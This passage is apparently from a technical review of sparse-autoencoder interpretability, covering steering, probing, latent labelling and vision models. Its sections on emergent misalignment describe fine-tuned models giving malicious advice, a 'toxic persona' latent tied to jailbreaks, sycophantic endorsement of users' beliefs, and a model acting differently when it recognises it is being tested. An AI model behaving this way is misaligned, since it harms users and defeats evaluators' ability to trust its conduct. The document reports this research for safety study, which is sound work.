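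### A good detector can be a poor steering vector

The table shows results averaged over the four layers. For prompting, a language model either rated the texts directly or wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional weight matrices.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
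| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on outputs | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but steered less than half as well. This is likely because the probe's weights also correct for unrelated properties, as in the earlier example of tone and topic, so steering with them shifts those properties too.

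The two SAE rows show that detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve, when Wu and colleagues replaced the labelled latent with the one that best separated the training examples. The dictionary therefore usually contained a good detector for the concept, but the Neuronpedia label often belonged to a worse one.

High detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the network's activations, reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute its score to statistical regularities in text written by language models. The two sets of training answers also came from different models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, so a difference in means may partly capture their different styles.

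Wu and colleagues also tested detection when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to real use. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the texts with the concept and raises few false alarms. Between the balanced set of texts and this one, F1 fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for the difference in means, depending on the layer, and from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32 for SAEs.

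The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer with no rating of 0 scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got a 0 on at least one of the three ratings. For the difference in means, the share was at least 76%. The difference in means had a modest lead over the SAE, beating it on 58.7% of concepts when ties count as half a win. Prompting scored much higher than both, at about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one.

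### ReFT-r1: one direction for both tasks

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) to learn a direction w that both detects a concept and steers towards it. Its detection value at each token is ReLU(h · w). During training, the method averages the largest detection values in a text and adds w, multiplied by this average, to every activation. It then adjusts w to make the model better at predicting answers that contain the concept. A penalty keeps the remaining detection values small.

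This combination worked much better than training for either goal alone. The probe, trained only to detect, scored 0.098 on steering. The vector trained only on outputs scored 0.026, although the same approach had produced the most flips in the sentiment experiments of Tigges and colleagues. AxBench rescales the vector between training and testing, which those experiments did not do.

In layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to LoRA (0.637) and prompting (0.698). In layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.401, against 1.072 for prompting. Its training data cost less than one cent per concept, so Wu and colleagues could also train dictionaries of directions for about 16,000 concepts. Unlike an SAE, such a dictionary can only contain concepts that someone has already listed.

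### Choosing latents with Stack Exchange tags

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly explain the poor SAE results. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties. If a label is wrong, difference in means still learns the labelled concept from examples of it, but SAE steering uses a latent that represents something else.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) therefore replaced the labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They used posts from eleven of its forums. For each pair of latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that makes scores comparable between rare and common tags and penalises false alarms heavily. After dropping tags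 with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each forum.

They steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents in layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average score was about as high as AxBench's result for LoRA but lower than the score for prompting. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so most of the deficit came from answers that were less fluent or less relevant to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

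The comparison with LoRA is weak because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the researchers did not train LoRA on the new ones. The new concepts are the tags for which their procedure had found the most reliable latents. They are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting scored higher on them too, so LoRA might have done the same. A fair test would run every method on the same list, including concepts for which the SAE has no good latent. The result may not extend to other models, because the researchers did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

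Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench uses a single steering strength for all latents, and present their own choice of a separate value for each latent as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they chose the strength for each method "independently for every concept", using five instructions to choose it and five others to test it. Both studies therefore adapt the strength to the concept.

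Jørgensen and Hansen's tuning procedure differed from AxBench's in other ways. They clamped the latent instead of adding its direction, and used 20 instructions per latent, choosing the strength on 15 at a time. This probably makes the choice more reliable, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement. They also tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's.

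The latents that the procedure selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from better labels and partly from better latents.

The automatic judge adds some noise. It gave a concept rating of 0 to an answer about horses when the target was "cavalry", and to computer code with a comment in Spanish when the target was "Spain". In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge was biased towards one method.

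### Latents that detect and latents that act

AxBench matches latents to concepts by what activates them, and Jørgensen and Hansen use a latent's effect on the output only as a filter. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this effect is a better guide. They first use the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to a latent's decoder direction, to find the 20 tokens that the direction favours most, and then compute two scores.

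- The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among these 20.
- The output score measures how much more likely one of the 20 becomes when the researchers strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is close to 1 if amplification makes such a token almost certain.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. When strongly steered with this latent, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that favours the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this latent at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

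Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, but few latents scored high on both. This helps explain why a better detector did not steer better in AxBench.

They then steered with these latents and counted how often any of the 20 favoured tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was about 0.5 or 0.6 per text for all latents, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a latent promotes the same tokens.

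AxBench is a more independent test. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. Rows marked "AxBench" are the original figures from Wu and colleagues, and the rest are from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
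| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents makes SAE steering two to three times better, which brings it close to ReFT-r1. But they compared their filtered latents with the original AxBench scores, and their own scores were already much higher than those before filtering. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31.

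They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They also averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer first. If one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and another has 0, 2 and 2, each scores 0 separately, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise the result but never lower it, so the scores from the two studies are not comparable.

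The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered SAE scores cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the scores for the difference in means and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter removed its latent.

Ranking latents by a single score can also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by their statistical scores was consistently not the best option across several steering methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if an SAE splits one concept across several latents.

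### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

SAE training aims for latents that people can understand, and researchers often assume that such latents will also be useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this assumption on 90 SAEs, which covered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted which new texts would activate a latent, and measured steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 latents from each SAE.

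Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298. This measure is 1 if every pair of SAEs comes in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if there is no relationship. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token (τ = 0.54), and disappeared for those with 520 or 820. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are uncertain. A weak relationship is not surprising, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs kept close to their random starting directions were almost as interpretable as normal ones.

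Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to select latents for steering. They amplify a latent and measure the change in the negative log probability of the most likely next token. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, this value falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. Latents that produce large changes in either direction are candidates. The measure depends only on how strongly a latent affects the model's prediction, not on what the latent represents.

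| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These figures support Arad and colleagues' main claim that selecting latents by their effect on the output improves steering. The researchers report that the new measure is 52.5% better than the output score, but this is the difference between two percentage gains, both measured against unselected latents. The scores in the table imply an improvement of 13% to 41%. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

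After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the latents were well chosen, an SAE's interpretability no longer helped to predict how well it steered. The study compared whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers with sparse features without relying on one existing latent. It uses gradient ascent on sparse features of a middle layer to adapt answers to six levels of learning, from remembering facts to creating something new. The method had the highest AxBench-style score at five of the six levels. At the "understand" level it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference in means. But a dense version of the optimisation reached 0.907, so most of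 the gain at that level seems to come from the optimisation rather than the sparse features.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Besides steering, another possible use of SAEs is to train a classifier on their latents instead of on the original activations. If the latents match meaningful features, such a classifier might need less data or work better on unfamiliar text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea under several difficult conditions. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but in every condition they did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations. Collections of classifiers that included SAE probes did not consistently beat collections without them, so the SAEs added little information that the other methods lacked.

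Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes worked very well, needed little compute and beat SAEs. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being, although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

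The comparison gives ordinary probes two advantages. A probe can use everything in the activation, while an SAE's code omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The probe is also trained on the concept being tested, whereas the SAE learned its latents without reference to that concept. But anyone building a detector from labelled examples can use the same advantages, so the negative results are relevant in practice.

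In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers accept that some future form of SAE may be useful for understanding, monitoring or controlling networks. They argue for measuring progress on useful tasks rather than by reconstruction error. The test suite SAEBench now includes a probing test based on their work, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

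### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* defends SAEs as better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That argument applies to AxBench and the probing studies, which test only known concepts, for which labelled examples are available, so methods that learn from such examples have an advantage.

AxBench gives some support to this argument. Its 500 concepts per layer came from SAE latents that language models had labelled. The difference in means and ReFT-r1 could then learn better directions for concepts that an SAE had already supplied. Wu and colleagues make a related point, describing the two approaches as complementary.

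However, researchers also need to compare SAEs with simpler methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues initially found SAEs promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, where the aim is to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, but they then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. The negative results on known concepts don't rule out a role for SAEs in discovery, but finding an interesting latent doesn't establish one. Researchers would have to show that SAEs lead them to real properties of a model or dataset that they would have missed with simpler methods, such as reading examples or training probes.

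## Joining the methods in language models: find a feature, then test it

Researchers who study language models often use an SAE to find candidate directions and steering to test them. The combined procedure has four steps.

1. Run an SAE on two sets of activations, for example from a model before and after extra training, and list the latents whose average activation differs most.
2. Label these latents from their top-activating examples, or from texts that an optimiser has built to activate them.
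3. Steer with each latent's decoder direction. If the label is right, adding the direction should produce the labelled behaviour in a model that lacks it, and subtracting it should weaken the behaviour in a model that has it.
4. Repeat step 3 with random directions of the same length, or with random latents from the same SAE.

The last step guards against generic effects, because any large enough vector can produce strange output.

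### The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o

The best-known example of this procedure concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found that training on bad advice about a single subject has the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

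The team searched for the cause in nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Eight had been trained on obviously incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance, and one on insecure code. To measure misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on correct advice or secure code did not become misaligned.

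The researchers used a TopK SAE they had trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before chat training. They compared each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, then narrowed down the latents by steering the original GPT-4o.

| Stage | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2.1 million |
| Largest increase in activation after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
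| Most misalignment when steered at a fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment at a strength chosen for each latent | 10 |

The fixed strength was 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. For the 40 remaining latents, the researchers tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

The latent with the strongest steering effect ranked tenth by activation increase. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The team labelled it "toxic persona".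 Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The steering results were consistent with the label. Adding the direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, for example by requesting unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered one wish. Subtracting the direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice.

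Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns many characters from its training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character would write bad advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character, which then appears in answers on other subjects. As evidence, they found that steering the original model with the toxic persona latent lowered its prediction error on every incorrect-advice dataset and raised it on almost all of the correct ones. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice could therefore reduce the loss just by activating this latent, but the result doesn't prove that it does.

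The latent may also be useful as a warning sign. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent's activation had already risen, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

### A replication with random latents as a control

The study's models trained on correct advice show that bad advice, rather than fine-tuning in general, activates the toxic persona latent. They don't show how much misalignment would result from steering in other directions at a similar strength. The ten latents were the strongest of 1,000, so part of their measured effect in the original model may be luck. They also suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is a more independent test.

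In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four open models. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned. They selected about 30 latents per model from those whose activation had changed most, choosing ones with relevant labels, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They also added a control, steering with 50 random latents per model from the same pool.

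For each latent, they recorded the highest misalignment rate at any steering strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. The table shows the averages for the three models with published figures.

| Model | Latents selected by label | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

Because both groups came from latents that had changed a lot, the labels must have helped identify the ones that cause misalignment. The averages are low because only a fifth of the selected latents had a clear effect. The strongest latent, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning produced in any of the four models.

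The results of the other steps agreed less well. How much a latent's activation changed did not predict how strongly it steered the model. The latents best at producing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activate the misalignment latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A latent's top-activating texts therefore don't show which training data will strengthen the behaviour. The format of the data or the style of model-written text seems to matter as well.

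### What the persona study could not rule out

Persona latents are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's later analysis, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest fall responds to instructional, explanatory text and to the marker at the start of each assistant reply. Restoring its activation brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the usual assistant character as well as strengthen a malicious one. However, many of the latents that could restore good behaviour in this way had little effect when researchers suppressed them in the original model.

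A change that appears after fine-tuning could also be a consequence of misalignment rather than its cause. The SAE came from the base model, so the toxic persona direction existed before fine-tuning, and steering shows that it can produce the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then intervening on them with matched random controls. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B model into a model that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned, which is evidence that the direction has a causal role, though the effect is small.

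Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their task was easier than a real audit. They knew which behaviour they wanted to find, had questions that triggered it, and compared models before and after a short, narrow round of training. To make the task more realistic, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. This tested only the ranking step, because they still needed the questions to measure the effect of steering.

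### Searching for causes with attribution

The OpenAI procedure steers only with latents whose activation changed a lot, so it can miss others that matter more. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address this with a method that needs only one model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one not. For each answer, they estimate how much the model's prediction error would rise if a latent's direction had only its average strength in the activation:

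−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the prediction error. Suppose g · d is −0.5 and the activation's reading along d is 3 above average. The estimate is 1.5, so the latent made the answer more likely. Another latent might have a g · d of −2 but an average reading, so its estimate is 0. It could push the model towards the answer, but it did not contribute here. The researchers rank latents by how much the estimate differs between the misaligned and the normal answers.

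In a model trained on bad health advice, the researchers ranked latents by attribution and by change in activation. They compared the top 100 from each ranking with the typical range for random latents. The attribution group included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The researchers found the same pattern in a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

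The same latent came first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable endorsement. GPT-5 described the latent's top-activating texts as long political arguments, but described the text produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Someone who saw only the top-activating examples might have labelled the latent "politics" and not tested it for misalignment.

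### Labels that miss what a latent does

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that a single steering run at one typical strength can also miss such differences. They varied the strength and compared steering with one latent, several latents together and random directions. In their main experiments, they asked Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They then ranked latents by how active each was in answers containing the model's typical introspective vocabulary.

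One highly ranked Qwen latent got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples contain phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers used it to steer the model's answers to eight questions about its own nature, with 96 answers at each steering strength.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

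Adding the direction made disclaimers rarer, though they should have stayed common if the label described the latent's effect. At +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but most of its answers repeated phrases. Only 12 of the 96 passed the researchers' tests for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

A Gemma latent with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of 36 answers containing disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The label is incomplete rather than wrong, because a reader could predict from it that subtracting the direction would reduce disclaimers, but not that the model would start to speak as "we".

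The study does not show how often labels fail in this way. The researchers screened all 50 of Qwen's top-ranked latents and found no others that switched the text to a different, coherent style. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the strengths that change its style. At least one latent behaved roughly as its label suggested. It responds to passages about humans creating art, and the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a strength of −1000 to 99% at +500.

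The researchers also showed why the random control must be the right size. They chose three Qwen latents related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, but with meaningless codes replacing some of the content.

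Three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. The Qwen directions overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, and a strength of 500 moves the activation by about 955, so a fair control uses a random direction at a strength of about 1,000 rather than 500. The next table shows how often the codes appeared.

| What the researchers changed | Answers with meaningless codes |
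|---|---|
| The three chosen latents together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Random directions of similar total size | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

These failures therefore depend on the particular directions as well as the size of the push. Random directions also did damage, reducing vocabulary variety to 65% of normal, so researchers need to compare the kind of damage each direction causes.

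A standard check for repeated words and very short answers also missed some of the damage, finding no problems at some strengths where the variety of vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal. A limit on incoherent answers, as in step 3 of OpenAI's search, is only as reliable as the judge or detector used to enforce it.

### Describing a latent by its effect on the output

A label based on the text that most activates a latent can miss the latent's effect on the model's output, so researchers can also base the label on that effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a latent that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

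*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing such labels. One uses the logit lens to list the tokens that a latent's direction favours or suppresses most. The other amplifies the latent on 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description. The logit lens needs one matrix multiplication per latent, which is far less computation than searching a dataset for top-activating examples.

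They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first group produced a higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the latent and two while amplifying other latents. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

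The table shows the share of descriptions that passed for SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Logit lens | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Change in token scores | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Combining the sources raised the input score by 10 percentage points and the output score by 8.4, compared with the best single source on each test. The input gain is more surprising, because output-based labels did worse on that test when used alone. The favoured tokens probably help the language model identify which of several patterns in the examples matters. But both tests are fairly lenient. A description can pass the input test with a tiny difference in activation, and the output test only requires the judge to distinguish a latent from two random ones.

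One latent shows how the two kinds of label can complement each other. It activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the latent promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

The researchers also compared labels from top-activating text with logit-lens labels for 100 latents. The two labels were similar for 41%, described complementary aspects for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the logit-lens label was a more general version of the other. The researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among latents in general.

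Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate latents that seem dead. Using these labels and token lists, the researchers built prompts that activated 62% of such latents in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers. Many of these prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they don't show that the latents are active in ordinary writing. The approach also works poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position in the text.

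### Tests of models before release

AI companies have begun to use these methods on models they are about to release. Anthropic's 2025 safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes its evaluations as the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. One concern was that the model might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model became more aware of evaluations during training, and that SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became more active.

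The researchers then steered along these latents. The test follows the same logic as OpenAI's persona study, but the expected result is the opposite. If suppressing a latent for "this is a test" makes the model behave worse, its good behaviour in ordinary tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A control with random latents is especially important because a large push in any direction could make behaviour worse.

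In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again lists SAE features among the interpretability methods in its alignment assessment, and describes this use as experimental. The other methods include attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

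## Joining the methods in vision models

Steering a language model produces text that a researcher can read. Most vision models are encoders, which only turn images into activations, so steering one just produces a different list of numbers. Researchers therefore interpret SAE latents in an encoder either by building images that activate them or by using a second model to turn a steered activation into words or a picture.

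### Feature visualisation of SAE latents

Feature visualisation can be applied to an SAE latent by changing only the target, so that the search maximises the latent's value instead of a channel's activation. The SAE's encoder computes that value with one more weighted sum, so backpropagation can run through the encoder and the network to the pixels.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and feature visualisation to five early layers of Inception-V1. Gorton trained the SAEs on activations at single positions in ImageNet photographs. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. To interpret a latent, Gorton looked at its visualisation and at photographs from ten levels of activation, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest examples.

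The curve detectors are probably the best-studied units in this network. Each one responds to curves of a particular orientation, but some orientations have no detector. Gorton fed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and sizes and recorded the responses of units and latents. Some latents closely matched known curve detectors, while others responded to the missing orientations. These recordings are stronger evidence than a visualisation because they show how the response changes as the curve rotates, not just where it peaks.

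The SAEs also split some units with mixed responses. One unit preferred boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE had separate latents for boundaries in general and for fur boundaries. Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The three latents that contributed most to this unit were two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was an error in the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents became stronger. This fits the suspicion, but absorption could also explain it, since a stronger penalty encourages absorption. If the network had a real double-curve feature alongside the two single-curve ones, merging it into the other two would lower the SAE's penalty and produce the same result.

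Gorton presents these findings as examples rather than a systematic test. In the two deepest of the five layers, each SAE covered only one branch, a group of channels with the same filter size. Later training an SAE on all branches of one layer revealed that many features are spread across branches, so the single-branch SAEs had missed some of them.

### Whether people find learned directions clearer than units

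The human experiments on feature visualisation all used single units, which superposition could make hard to interpret. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better with directions from a dictionary than with single units. The study had 481 participants and used two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

The researchers learned the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. Like an SAE, this method rebuilds activations as sums of directions, but it allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. That suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on them. They kept the direction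 that was most often the strongest, so every unit had a matching direction.

Participants did the two-photograph task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced. All the reference images were photographs, so the study compares units with directions but does not test feature visualisation.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed without recognising the pattern. For example, if the weakly activating photographs all showed monkeys, people only had to reject the new photograph of a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore took the weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

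| Experiment | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the matched ResNet50 experiment, switching from units to directions reduced errors by more than a third. Directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while units showed no significant trend. The directions may have had a small advantage, because the researchers probably fitted them to some of the same photographs that participants later saw.

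People did about equally well on the units of ResNet50 and VGG16, but significantly better on ResNet50's directions than on VGG16's. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found that newer and larger models are no easier to interpret, but they tested units, and the finding might not hold for directions.

### Clicking on the feature

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a more general problem with the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating photographs helped them rule out an answer. The accuracies of about 80% in earlier studies are therefore less impressive than they seem,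 and the baseline for comparison differs between models.

The researchers designed two new tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate, and used them to study SAE latents in six vision transformers. For each latent, participants saw an image synthesised with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and heat maps showing where the latent was active in each photograph. They then either described the latent in a sentence or clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active.

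The score for a click depends on the latent's heat map for the new photograph. A click on a point with the map's average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores 1. If the average value is at the 70th percentile of the map, a click on a point at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top, so it scores 0.75.

The analysis covered 377 participants and almost 6,000 latents. The table shows each model's median click score and how confident people were in their written descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

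| Model | Training | Click score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 0.803 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.797 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 0.796 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.714 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.710 | 3.68 |

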